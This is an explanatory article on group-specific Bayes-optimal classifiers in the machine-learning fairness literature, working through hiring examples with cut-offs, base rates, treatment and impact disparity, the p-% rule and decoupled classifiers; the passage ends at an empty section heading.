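# Group-specific Bayes-optimal classifiers and treatment disparity

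## What do Bayes-optimal classifier, class prior and treatment disparity mean?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes, for instance loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. The Bayes-optimal classifier is the rule with the lowest possible expected error for a known distribution of cases, given the inputs it may use. If those inputs include a person's social group, such as sex or race, the best rule can give different answers for two people whose records are otherwise identical. The statistics are old and fairly simple, but people dispute whether an employer, a lender or a court should use such a rule, and what should happen when they also want to select people from each group at similar rates. Much of the vocabulary of that dispute comes from *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2018),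 where "ML" stands for machine learning.

### A hiring case

An employer has to decide which applicants to hire. The employer knows some features of each applicant, x. Here x is a single test score, though in practice it might include dozens of features. Each applicant also has an outcome, y, which is 1 if the person is qualified, meaning they would do the job well, and 0 otherwise. The employer cannot see y when deciding. Each applicant also belongs to a group, z, which is either a or b.

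Suppose the two groups are the same size and the test works equally well in both. Qualified people score 60 on average and unqualified people score 40, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The groups differ only in the share of members who are qualified, which is 50% in group a and 20% in group b. This share is called the class prior, or base rate, and is written π. It is the probability an employer would assign to a random member of the group being qualified before seeing their test score.

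The score then shifts that probability to the class probability, η(x,z), which is the probability that the outcome is positive for a person with features x in group z. Among applicants from group z with score x, η is the share who would do the job well. In practice, someone has to estimate η from past records, which may be sparse or misstate who was qualified. For now, we assume the employer knows it exactly.

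### Why the threshold is one half, and when it moves

Take a single applicant with class probability η.

- If the employer says yes, the decision is correct with probability η.
- If the employer says no, it is correct with probability 1 − η.
- So yes is at least as good a bet as no exactly when η ≥ 1 − η, which is to say when η ≥ 1/2.

If the employer has no quota to fill, the decision on one applicant doesn't affect the others, so choosing the more likely answer for each applicant gives the highest overall accuracy. Some error remains. An applicant with η = 0.9 gets a yes but has a 10% chance of being unqualified, and for an applicant with η = 0.5, either answer has a 50% chance of being wrong. The Bayes error is the average of the smaller of η and 1 − η over all applicants. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses this identity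 to estimate the Bayes error from data. No algorithm can achieve a lower error with the same inputs, though better inputs can reduce it.

Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but decision-makers often don't. A lender who approves a defaulter may lose most of the loan, while a lender who refuses a good borrower loses only the interest. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the decision, so they can be scaled to add up to 1. If a wrong yes costs c and a wrong no costs 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1, then saying yes costs c(1 − η) on average and saying no costs (1 − c)η. Saying yes therefore costs no more than saying no when c(1 − η) ≤ (1 − c)η, which simplifies to η ≥ c. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, credit this result to a 2001 paper by Elkan.

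A lender who loses nine times as much on a default as on a missed good customer has c = 0.9, and should lend only to people at least 90% likely to repay. If a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive, the threshold drops to 1/4, as in the worked example of unequal costs in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023). When c = 1/2, the rule again maximises accuracy.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) reach the same rule in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* by counting benefits instead of mistakes. Their "immediate utility" is the average of yd − cd, where d is the decision, 1 for yes and 0 for no. This equals the average of d(η − c). Each person selected adds η − c to the total, so one should select exactly the people for whom η − c is positive. They apply this to detention before trial, where "yes" means detaining a defendant and c is the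 cost of one detention, measured in violent crimes prevented. The data don't determine c, so someone has to choose it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes c is the same for every defendant and ignores the long-term effects of a policy.

Lipton and colleagues adopt this utility and show that accuracy is a special case of it. Accuracy equals twice the immediate utility at c = 1/2, plus a constant that no decision rule can change. (Their printed proof has a sign wrong in the constant: it should be one minus the overall share of positives. The conclusion survives.)

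### Thresholds and cut-offs

The threshold discussed so far is the class probability above which the employer says yes. Employers more often use a cut-off, which is a value of the observed score. For example, an employer might hire anyone who scores 50 or more. Within one group, the distinction hardly matters because a higher score means a higher class probability, so each cut-off corresponds to exactly one threshold.

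With two groups, the translation depends on the group. A score of exactly 50 is halfway between the two averages, so qualified and unqualified people are equally likely to get it. The class probability therefore stays at the class prior, which is 50% for an applicant from group a and 20% for an applicant from group b. An employer who uses a single cut-off of 50 is applying a threshold of 1/2 to group a and 1/5 to group b, perhaps without knowing it. An employer who wants a threshold of 1/2 for both groups has to require a higher score from group b.

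Each of these employers can claim to hold everybody to the same standard, which is how Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a uniform threshold on risk. But an applicant from group b who scored 52 and lost out to someone from group a who scored 51 would probably disagree that the standard was the same.

Papers in this field tend to use "threshold" for both a cutoff on the score and a cutoff on the probability. Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate race-specific thresholds with a jurisdiction that detains white defendants who score above 4 and black defendants who score above 6 on a risk scale. The ambiguity doesn't matter as long as a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group. In the hiring case, the same score corresponds to different probabilities in different groups, so the reader has to check whether "the same line for everyone" is a line on the score or on the probability.

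### Treatment disparity and impact disparity

In Lipton and colleagues' terms, a decision rule shows treatment disparity if it formally treats members of different groups differently. It shows impact disparity if outcomes differ between the groups, whether or not anyone intended that. Treatment parity and impact parity are the absence of these disparities.

The paper defines these terms in words, and an anonymous conference reviewer found their exact meaning surprisingly hard to determine and asked for formal definitions. A formal definition of treatment parity that fits the paper's usage is that d(x,a) = d(x,b) for every x, meaning that changing only an applicant's group never changes the decision. A group-blind rule always satisfies this because it does not take z as an input, but a group-aware rule, which does take z, usually does not.

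One employer's rule, "hire at 50 or above", is group-blind and has treatment parity. The other's rule, "hire when the class probability is at least 1/2", is group-aware because working out the probability requires knowing the applicant's group. It has treatment disparity because an applicant who scores 52 is hired in group a but rejected in group b. So a rule can apply the same probability threshold to everyone and still have treatment disparity.

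To measure impact disparity, Lipton and colleagues compare groups' selection rates in two ways. A group's selection rate, q, is the share of its members who get the positive decision. The Calders-Verwer gap is the difference q_a − q_b, where a is the advantaged group. The p-% rule requires the ratio q_b/q_a to be at least p/100.

With the cut-off at 50, about 84% of qualified applicants and about 16% of unqualified applicants pass in either group. Overall, 50% of group a and 29.5% of group b pass. The impact disparity is large even though the employer never looks at group membership. The Calders-Verwer gap is 20.5 percentage points and the ratio of pass rates is 0.59, so the cut-off satisfies a 50% rule but fails an 80% rule.

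The two measures can disagree about which of two employers is doing worse:

| Selection rate, group a | Selection rate, group b | Calders-Verwer gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29.5% | 20.5 points | 59% |
| 5% | 2% | 3 points | 40% |
| 90% | 75% | 15 points | 83% |

If an employer hires 5% of one group and 2% of the other, the gap is only 3 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.4, which is very low. At high selection rates, the gap can be large even when the ratio is fairly close to 1. A limit on impact disparity therefore has to specify which measure it applies to. For scarce goods like jobs, limiting the ratio is much stricter.

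The p-% rule generalises an American guideline, the four-fifths or 80% rule, which *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) traces to California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) introduced the p-% rule to this literature in *Fairness Constraints*. Their version uses the smaller of q_b/q_a and q_a/q_b, so it detects a disparity in either direction. Lipton and colleagues use only q_b/q_a, which can exceed 100%.

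Both measures are calculated from decisions alone, without regard to who was actually qualified. Zafar and colleagues think this suits cases where past decisions were biased and the records reflect that bias. They write that where trustworthy outcomes exist, those outcomes may explain unequal selection, and impact disparity "may be a rather misleading notion of fairness".

### The legal terms are different

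The technical names deliberately echo two doctrines of American discrimination law, disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Congressional Research Service, in *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), describes disparate treatment as intentional harm based on race, sex or another proscribed motive. Treatment disparity doesn't depend on intent, and one could check for it by reading the code. An employer who picks a group-blind test because it will screen out group b has treatment parity but is still guilty of disparate treatment. Lipton and colleagues mention the literacy tests that officials once used to keep people from voting. Conversely, Xiang and Raji, in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019), call it "highly contestable" to equate disparate treatment with the use of a protected attribute in an algorithm, as Zafar and colleagues had done, because an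 algorithm has no intentions.

Disparate impact requires more than unequal selection rates. According to the Congressional Research Service, a plaintiff has to identify a particular practice and show that it causes a substantial difference. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business, and the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory practice that would serve as well. For example, if a stockroom hires only people over six feet tall, the rule excludes far more women than men. The employer may answer that staff must reach the top shelves, and the applicants may reply that shorter staff could use step stools. In employment cases, a ratio of selection rates below 80% generally helps a plaintiff show a substantial difference, but it does not win the case by itself. The 80% threshold comes from federal guidelines that the Equal Employment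 Opportunity Commission was close to withdrawing in October 2026, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### The 2018 paper

Zachary Lipton and Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the paper with Julian McAuley of the University of California, San Diego. They posted a first version in November 2017 and presented the final one at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2018. The first version had the legal terms "disparate impact" and "disparate treatment" in its title. In the published version they changed these to "impact disparity" and "treatment disparity", and explained that a method can achieve the technical parities and still miss the legal and ethical aims behind them.

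Lipton and colleagues started from the fact that anyone willing to use group membership openly can equalise selection rates by setting a different threshold for each group. The question in their title is whether one can reduce the disparity in outcomes without doing that. Earlier researchers had thought so, and had built what Lipton and colleagues named disparate learning processes (DLPs), which are training methods that use group membership while learning but output a group-blind rule. The earliest one they cite, from 2008, used the protected characteristic to remove unacceptable rules from an expert system.

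The method of Zafar and colleagues was their main example. It trains an ordinary classifier, such as a logistic regression, while keeping the covariance between group membership and an applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary small, so that members of one group do not fall disproportionately on the favourable side. The covariance is a proxy for the p-% rule, which is hard to optimise directly. The trained classifier uses only x. Zafar and colleagues presented this as a way to avoid both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

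Such methods assume that the protected characteristic may be used in training even where using it in the decision would be impermissible. Lipton and colleagues set out to challenge that practice by asking how a DLP affects individual applicants and how it compares with a rule that uses the group openly. The reviewer who wanted formal definitions also complained that this focus was narrower than the title. A critique of DLPs leaves open whether another kind of method could reduce impact disparity without treatment disparity.

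## Why does the most accurate rule draw a different line for each group?

The probability that an applicant with a given score is qualified depends on the share of the applicant's group that is qualified and on how much more common that score is among the group's qualified members than among its unqualified ones. If either differs between groups, the same probability threshold can correspond to different score cut-offs.

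### From Bayes' rule to a cut-off

Write f₁(x) for how common a score of x is among a group's qualified members (strictly, its probability density) and f₀(x) for how common it is among the unqualified. Among everyone in the group who scores x, qualified people appear in proportion to πf₁(x) and unqualified people in proportion to (1 − π)f₀(x). Bayes' rule gives the class probability as the qualified share of the total:

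η = πf₁(x) / [πf₁(x) + (1 − π)f₀(x)]

The rule for saying yes follows in three steps.

- Divide η by 1 − η to get the odds that the person is qualified. The denominator cancels, leaving η/(1 − η) = [π/(1 − π)] × [f₁(x)/f₀(x)].
- The class probability is at least 1/2 exactly when these odds are at least 1, so the employer should say yes when f₁(x)/f₀(x) ≥ (1 − π)/π.
- Take logarithms of both sides: say yes when ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)] ≥ ln[(1 − π)/π].

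The likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) measures how strongly the features indicate that a person is qualified. The right-hand side is the value this ratio must exceed for a yes to be more likely to be correct than a no. Both sides use figures from the person's own group.

Unequal costs change the threshold from 1/2 to c, which adds the term ln[c/(1 − c)] to the right-hand side of the same formula. A low class prior raises the likelihood ratio needed for a positive prediction, but the costs can lower it again. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, gives an extreme example in which the target occurs once in a million cases, a false alarm costs 100 and a correct detection earns 1,000,000. The rarity and the reward cancel, so a likelihood ratio of about 100 is enough.

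*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) states the classical result for two groups. Every rule with the lowest possible error uses a probability threshold of 1/2 in both groups, and such rules can differ only in how they treat people at exactly 1/2. Using the same probability threshold can require a different cut-off on the features for each group.

### The cut-off in the hiring case

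Suppose scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) in each outcome class, with mean μ₁ for the qualified, a lower mean μ₀ for the unqualified, and the same standard deviation σ for both. The squared terms in the two curves cancel, and the log-likelihood ratio becomes a straight line in x:

ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)] = [(μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²] × [x − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2]

Setting this equal to ln[(1 − π)/π] and solving for x gives the cut-off:

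x* = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2 + [σ²/(μ₁ − μ₀)] × ln[(1 − π)/π]

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages. The second term raises the cut-off when fewer than half the group are qualified and lowers it when more than half are.

In the hiring case, the midpoint is 50 and σ²/(μ₁ − μ₀) is 100/20 = 5. Half of group a are qualified, so the logarithm is ln 1 = 0 and the cut-off stays at 50. In group b, 20% are qualified, so the logarithm is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and the cut-off is 50 + 5 × 1.39 ≈ 56.9.

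Now take two applicants who both score 53, one from each group. If 10,000 people from each group take the test, those who score within half a point of 53 break down roughly as follows:

| | Qualified | Unqualified | Share qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 156 | 86 | 65% |
| Group b | 62 | 137 | 31% |

The most accurate rule accepts the applicant from group a and refuses the one from group b. In both groups, a score of 53 is about 1.8 times as common among qualified people as among unqualified people, so it is equally strong evidence for both applicants. The decisions differ only because the class priors differ. Whether the refused applicant has been wronged is a moral question that can't be answered by this calculation.

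Switching from a single cut-off of 50 to the group-specific rule also lowers group b's hiring rate from 29.5% to 16%, while group a's stays at 50%. In this example, the more accurate rule increases the impact disparity.

The distance between the two cut-offs depends on how precise the test is. If the standard deviation were 5 instead of 10, group b's cut-off would be only 51.7, because the class prior matters less when the score is precise. If it were 20, the cut-off would be 77.7, well above the average score of a qualified person. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (Ghojogh and Crowley, 2019) puts the boundary between the two averages, which holds when the classes are about equally common but can fail when one is much rarer. Changing the costs of errors moves both cut-offs by the same amount. An employer with a threshold of 0.9 would require about 61.0 from group a and 67.9 from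 group b, still 6.9 points apart.

### Where the class prior comes from

Economists studying discrimination described this rule long before the machine-learning literature on fairness did. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, model an employer who sees a worker's group and a noisy signal, such as a test result, and decides whether to assign the worker to a demanding job. The signal depends on qualification in the same way in both groups. The employer does best by setting a minimum signal for each group, and this minimum falls as the share of qualified workers in the group rises.

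In their model, though, the share of qualified workers is partly a result of the rule, because workers become qualified only if doing so improves their chances enough to justify the cost. In the hiring example, becoming qualified raises a group a member's chance of being hired from 16% to 84%, a gain of 68 percentage points. In group b, which faces a higher cut-off, the chance rises from 4.5% to 62%, a gain of 57.5 points, so its members have less reason to become qualified. Coate and Loury prove that two groups with identical costs of becoming qualified can end up with different class priors. Employers set each group's standard based on its prior, and workers' responses to that standard confirm the prior. The employers' beliefs are accurate, but the difference exists only because employers expect it. The formula can therefore be right about today's applicants without implying that the groups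 differ in anything but the standard they face.

Class priors also change for other reasons. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study cases where the share of positive outcomes in a group changes over time while the features of positive and negative cases stay the same. For example, a disease might become more common in one group although its symptoms have not changed. Their other examples are loan default and reoffending, and they think the assumption is most plausible when baseline risk or exposure changes. Their method estimates the new priors from data without known outcomes and then corrects the old class probabilities. In the hiring case, if the qualified share of group b rose from 20% to 36%, its cut-off would fall to 52.9 and the applicant who scored 53 would get the job. The employer would only need to update π and could keep the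 same test and model of scores.

### Several features

With more than one feature, the cut-off becomes a boundary. Suppose the employer also scores an interview, with the same averages and spread as the test, and the two scores are independent among the qualified and among the unqualified. Their log-likelihood ratios then add. The most accurate rule accepts people whose scores total at least 100 in group a and at least 106.9 in group b. On a graph with the test on one axis and the interview on the other, the two boundaries are parallel lines.

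The same holds for any number of normally distributed features, including correlated ones, if both outcome classes have the same covariance matrix (the features' variances and correlations). Ghojogh and Crowley show that the boundary is then a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions, and that the class priors affect only its constant term. If two groups differ only in their priors, each feature gets the same weight in both groups, and their boundaries are parallel.

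If the features are distributed differently in the two groups, the boundary can tilt. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but interview scores are less informative in group b because their standard deviation is 20 instead of 10. A feature's weight is the difference between its averages for qualified and unqualified people, divided by its variance, so the interview's weight in group b drops to a quarter of the test's. One extra point on the test then makes up for four points lost in the interview in group b, compared with one point in group a.

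The two boundaries now cross, so neither group has the easier rule overall. Someone with 54 on the test and 44 in the interview gets a yes only in group b, while someone with 48 on the test and 56 in the interview gets a yes only in group a.

The boundary is curved when the qualified and the unqualified in the same group have different spreads. The squared terms then no longer cancel, and Ghojogh and Crowley derive a quadratic boundary. (Their printed formula mistakenly inverts the difference of the two covariance matrices instead of taking the difference of their inverses, but the boundary is quadratic either way.) With only one feature, the rule can have a second cut-off. Suppose half of a group is qualified, with scores averaging 60 and a standard deviation of 10, while the unqualified average 40 with a standard deviation of 20. The most accurate rule accepts scores between 47.6 and 85.7.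 It rejects anyone above that range because the few people who score so high are more likely to be unqualified, given the wider spread of unqualified scores.

If the bell curves implied rejecting the best scorers, an employer would probably doubt the curves rather than reject those workers. Coate and Loury exclude such cases by assuming that a higher signal never makes a worker less likely to be qualified.

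### Equal priors, different cut-offs

The most accurate boundaries can differ between groups even when the class priors are equal and the rule uses a single score. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but a test gives members of group b 5 points fewer than equally qualified members of group a. If the most accurate cut-off for group a is 50, the one for group b is 45. The group-aware rule accepts an applicant from group b who scores 47, while a group-blind cut-off of 50 would refuse them. In this case, the group-aware rule corrects for a defect in the test.

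A difference in reliability has less obvious effects. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, analyse a 1972 model by the economist Edmund Phelps in which a test score equals true skill plus random error. The best estimate of a worker's skill is a weighted average:

estimated skill = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × score

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. When the test is less reliable, the employer should give more weight to the group average.

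Suppose true skill averages 50 and has the same bell-curve spread in both groups, but the test's reliability is 0.8 for group a and 0.5 for group b. Call a worker qualified if their true skill is at least 60. Both groups then have the same class priors, and the threshold of 1/2 means requiring an estimated skill of at least 60. A worker from group a needs a score of 62.5, and a worker from group b needs 70. If the job only requires a skill of 40, the order reverses, and group a needs 37.5 while group b needs only 30. Selective jobs are therefore harder to get for members of the group with the less reliable test, and undemanding jobs are easier.

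Which group has the less reliable test is an empirical question. Phelps assumed that tests were more reliable for black workers, which Aigner and Cain found unappealing. They cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used in American college admissions, predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white students. They thought it did not matter if a test understated one group's scores by a constant amount, because an employer could add the missing points back. This works only if the employer knows how many points to add and is willing to use group membership.

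### When the boundaries coincide

For a given threshold, the two groups' rules agree when, at every feature value x that occurs in both groups, the class probabilities η(x,a) and η(x,b) fall on the same side of the threshold (ignoring exact ties). The rules agree at every threshold only if η(x,a) = η(x,b) for every such x, which means that group membership adds no information about the outcome once the features are known.

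By Bayes' rule, the two groups have the same cut-off only if an opposite difference in the likelihood ratios exactly cancels any difference in the prior odds. For example, suppose 20% of group b are qualified, as before, but its members score 6.9 points lower than people with the same outcome in group a. Group b's lower prior raises its cut-off by 6.9 points and its lower scores reduce it by 6.9, so the cut-off ends up at 50, the same as group a's.

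Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, sort the ways in which groups can differ into four basic kinds, which can also occur together:

| Kind of difference | Same in both groups | Differs between groups | Same boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Chance of the outcome, given the features | How common each feature value is | Yes |
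| Outcome shift | How common each feature value is | Chance of the outcome, given the features | Not in general |
| Label shift | Features within each outcome class | Class prior | Not in general |
| Presentation shift | Class prior | Features within each outcome class | Not in general |

The hiring case is label shift because the test works identically in both groups and only the priors differ. The test that lowers everyone's score in group b by 5 points is presentation shift.

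As an example of covariate shift, suppose the only feature is whether an applicant has completed a training course. In both groups, 70% of trained people and 10% of untrained people would do the job well. Two-thirds of group a have taken the course and one-sixth of group b have, so the base rates are 50% and 20%, as in the hiring case. Yet the most accurate rule for both groups is to hire the trained applicants and refuse the rest. A difference in base rates therefore justifies a different boundary only if the features don't already account for that difference.

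As an example of outcome shift, suppose half of each group has taken the course, but trained people from group b succeed only 40% of the time, perhaps because they get less support once hired. The most accurate rule then hires trained people from group a and nobody from group b.

Whether a problem counts as covariate shift also depends on what the employer has measured. If the employer knew only that 50% of one group and 20% of the other are qualified, group membership would be highly informative, but it adds nothing to the prediction once the employer has the training records. Better features can remove the reason for a group-aware rule even if the groups don't change.

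Pfohl and colleagues find that covariate shift is the only one of the four in which knowing the group isn't expected to improve predictions. But better predictions don't always change decisions. Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, and in both groups 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people pass a test. Someone who passes has an 80% chance of being qualified in the first group and a 63% chance in the second. With a threshold of 50%, the employer accepts everyone who passes and rejects everyone who fails, in both groups. The groups' rules differ only if the employer moves the threshold, for example to 70%. With a finely graded score, some people will usually fall between the two groups' cut-offs.

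Pfohl and colleagues also describe an exception. If hardly any feature value occurs in both groups, the features nearly always identify a person's group, so a group-blind rule can apply that group's boundary. The best group-blind and group-aware rules then make nearly the same decisions, whatever kind of difference between the groups underlies the data.

Sharing a boundary is also different from having equal outcomes. With the training course, both groups face the same rule, but the employer hires 67% of one and 17% of the other. With the test that takes 5 points from group b, the cut-offs differ, but the employer hires half of each group. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) works out when the most accurate group-aware rule gives qualified people in two groups the same chance of a yes. For a single normally distributed score, this holds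 at every threshold exactly when three things match across the groups: the prior odds, the ratio of the two classes' standard deviations, and the distance between the two classes' averages measured in standard deviations. The averages themselves can be anywhere on the scale.

Differences between groups in real data rarely fall into a single category. Pfohl and colleagues compared models with and without race and ethnicity on two prediction tasks built from American census data. When the task was to predict whether someone had public health insurance, including group membership improved predictions for nearly all groups, and differences in the other features did not generally explain why the model performed better for some groups than for others. When the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, the improvements were smaller and the other features explained more of the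 differences in performance between groups. The income task is therefore closer to covariate shift, which an analyst could not have learned from the base rates alone.

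## How much accuracy does knowing the group add?

An employer who ignores group membership may lose little accuracy, even when the best decision boundaries differ between two groups. The loss depends on how many decisions would change if the employer knew the group, and on how much better the changed decisions would be.

### The best group-blind rule

An employer who doesn't know an applicant's group has to go by everyone who has the same features, whichever group they belong to. Write P(z|x) for the share of people with features x who belong to group z. The class probability without the group is then a weighted average:

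η(x) = P(a|x) × η(x,a) + P(b|x) × η(x,b)

The argument for a threshold of 1/2 works as before, so the most accurate group-blind rule says yes when η(x) ≥ 1/2.

Of the 441 applicants in the earlier table who score about 53, 218 are qualified. That is just under half, so the group-blind employer rejects them all, including the 242 from group a whom a group-aware employer would accept.

To work out the cost of blindness, take one applicant with class probability η(x,z). A yes is wrong with probability 1 − η and a no with probability η, so giving the worse answer adds |2η(x,z) − 1| to the chance of a mistake. If the group-blind and group-aware rules give the same answer, ignoring the group costs nothing for that applicant. So:

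extra error from blindness = the average of |2η(x,z) − 1| over all applicants, counting zero wherever the two rules agree

A wrong decision about a borderline case adds little expected loss. Refusing someone with a class probability of 0.9 adds 0.8 expected mistakes, while refusing someone at 0.52 adds only 0.04. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, each wrong decision is weighted by |η(x,z) − c|, the distance between the class probability and the threshold.

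### The gain in the hiring case

The test works the same way in both groups, so the group-blind employer can treat all applicants as a single group in which 35% are qualified. The cut-off formula then gives 50 + 5 × ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 53.1.

| | Best group-blind rule | Best group-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, group a | 53.1 | 50 |
| Cut-off, group b | 53.1 | 56.9 |
| Error, group a | 17.0% | 15.9% |
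| Error, group b | 12.5% | 11.2% |
| Error, everyone | 14.8% | 13.5% |
| Selection rate, group a | 42.5% | 50% |
| Selection rate, group b | 22.7% | 16.0% |
| Qualified applicants hired, group a | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| Qualified applicants hired, group b | 75.5% | 62.1% |

Knowing the group changes the decision for about 7% of applicants and prevents about 12 mistakes per 1,000, calculated before rounding. Out of 1,000 applicants from group a, the group-aware employer hires 75 more, of whom 43 are qualified and 32 are not. Out of 1,000 from group b, the employer turns away 67 more, of whom 40 are unqualified and 27 are qualified. Most of the changed decisions are improvements, but the majority is small because everyone affected is fairly close to the threshold.

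The measured gain from knowing the group also depends on which single cut-off is used for comparison. A single cut-off of 50 has an error of 15.9%, and almost half of the improvement from there to 13.5% comes from picking a better single cut-off, which doesn't require knowing anybody's group.

Knowing the group affects selection rates much more than accuracy. The Calders-Verwer gap grows from 19.8 to 34 percentage points, and the ratio of selection rates falls from 53% to 32%. **An employer who uses group membership only to be more accurate makes the impact disparity considerably worse here.** The change also affects qualified applicants, who have the same chance of being hired in either group under the group-blind rule. Pfohl and colleagues show that this equality holds for any group-blind rule under label shift, where the groups differ only in their class priors, but that the best group-aware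 rule does not generally preserve it.

Using the group sometimes narrows the gap in selection rates instead of widening it. In the earlier example, the test gives members of group b 5 points too few, and half of each group is qualified. The best group-blind cut-off is 47.5, which selects 56% of group a and 44% of group b. The group-aware rule selects half of each group and reduces the error from 16.6% to 15.9%.

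### Small groups bear most of the cost

Suppose group b makes up 10% of applicants instead of half, and the original test and priors still apply. The best group-blind cut-off drops to 50.6, close to the best one for group a. Group a's error is then within 0.1 percentage points of the lowest possible, but group b's is 15.0%, when it could be 11.2%. Ignoring group membership raises the average error across all applicants by only about 0.4 points, even though it raises group b's error by almost 4 points.

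In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) prove a general limit of this kind. They measure how far a prediction is from a person's true class probability, instead of counting wrong decisions. By this measure, the average gain from separate rules is at most the smaller group's share of the population times the average difference between the two groups' class probabilities, taken over the smaller group's members. This is because a group-blind rule could use the larger group's probabilities for everyone, and then only the smaller group would get wrong predictions.

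Because an average can neglect a minority in this way, Wang and colleagues prefer to judge a rule by the group it serves worst. They find that separate rules help most when the groups have similar features but different class probabilities. In the earlier example of outcome shift, 70% of trained people succeed in group a but only 40% in group b. The best single prediction for trained people is 55%, which is 15 points off for each group, and more data would not reduce this error.

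### Learning from limited records

All of these comparisons assume that the employer knows the class probabilities. In that case, separate rules are never less accurate overall than a shared one, since the employer could always choose the same rule for both groups. But if the employer has to estimate the probabilities from past records, splitting the records by group leaves less data for each rule, and the smaller group may end up with a less accurate rule than the shared one.

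Suppose the employer has records of only ten past applicants from group b. There is an 11% chance that none of the ten was qualified. An employer who relied on such records alone would conclude that nobody in group b is qualified and reject them all. The error rate in group b would be 20%, compared with 12.5% under the group-blind rule.

Training one model on everyone, with group membership as an input, may still be less accurate than training a separate model for each group. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is high enough. Including group membership adds a fixed amount to one group's total, but every other feature keeps the same weight in both groups. This works in the hiring case, where the two groups'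 best boundaries are parallel. But if a feature is a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other, no linear classifier can be right more than half the time in both groups, even with group membership as an input.

Dwork and colleagues call the resulting loss the cost of coupling. They define it as the largest possible difference, over all distributions of people, between the error of the best single classifier of a given type and the error of the best set of separate ones. They prove that it is at least 1/4 for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size. The proof for linear classifiers uses four equally common kinds of people, defined by their group and a yes-or-no feature that predicts opposite outcomes in the two groups. A single linear classifier gets at most three of the four kinds right, while two separate ones get all four. Because this is a worst case, the loss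 on real data may be much smaller.

Their remedy is to train a separate classifier for each group, which they call a decoupled classifier. To deal with the shortage of data, they use transfer learning, so each group's classifier also learns from other groups' records. The group's own records count fully, and the others count with a weight θ between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 the groups are entirely separate, and at θ = 1 all records count equally. They choose the θ that predicts best on records held back from training. In their theoretical analysis, the best weight falls to zero once a group has enough records of its own. The method can also take selection rates into account when choosing among each group's candidate classifiers.

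Dwork and colleagues tested separate models for each group, trained with transfer learning, on 45 public datasets using least-squares regression. This method reduced the error on many datasets and increased it much less often. Without transfer learning, a single model with the group as an input did significantly better than separate models on a number of datasets. So the shortage of data within each group is a problem, and borrowing records from other groups often helps. The experiments are weak evidence of how much race or sex would add to a prediction, because Dwork and colleagues didn't have those attributes and used an arbitrary yes-or-no feature from each dataset instead.

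### Preference guarantees

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) point out in *Fairness without Harm* that transfer learning can still leave a small group worse off. They argue that a model that treats groups differently should do so in each group's interest, and propose two conditions. R_z(h) denotes the error of model h on new people from group z, h_z the model assigned to that group, and h₀ a model trained on everyone without using the group.

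- Rationality: R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h₀) for every group, so no group would do better with the group-blind model.
- Envy-freeness: R_z(h_z) ≤ R_z(h_w) for every pair of groups z and w, so no group would do better with another group's model.

Under these conditions, people who wanted accurate predictions would have no reason to hide their group or lie about it.

Checking the conditions takes a lot of data when the differences are small. Ustun and colleagues prove a sufficient condition in which the number of records a group needs is inversely proportional to the square of its advantage in accuracy. A group whose own model is 1 percentage point better needs about 100 times as many records as one whose model is 10 points better.

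Their training procedure starts with one model for everybody and repeatedly splits the population by attributes such as age and sex. It then uses a statistical test on held-back data to discard any arrangement with a violation, meaning a group that would be better off with a different model. On five datasets, covering income, rearrest, violent reoffending, sleep apnoea and lung cancer, the version that directly minimised errors produced no detectable violations on new data. Separate logistic regressions for every subgroup produced violations on three of the five. For sleep apnoea, the procedure produced only two models for six groups. One weakness is that the test's default assumption is no harm, so it could easily miss harm to a very small group.

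A more basic limitation is that people don't always want an accurate decision. The group-aware rule in the hiring case satisfies both conditions. Group b's error is 11.2% under its own cut-off, compared with 12.5% under the group-blind one and 15.9% under group a's. But members of group b are hired less often under their own cut-off, and most applicants want the job whether or not the employer would be right to hire them. Ustun and colleagues have medicine in mind, where patients generally benefit from a correct diagnosis, and they consider parity between groups a more suitable aim for hiring and sentencing.

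### When using the group makes predictions worse

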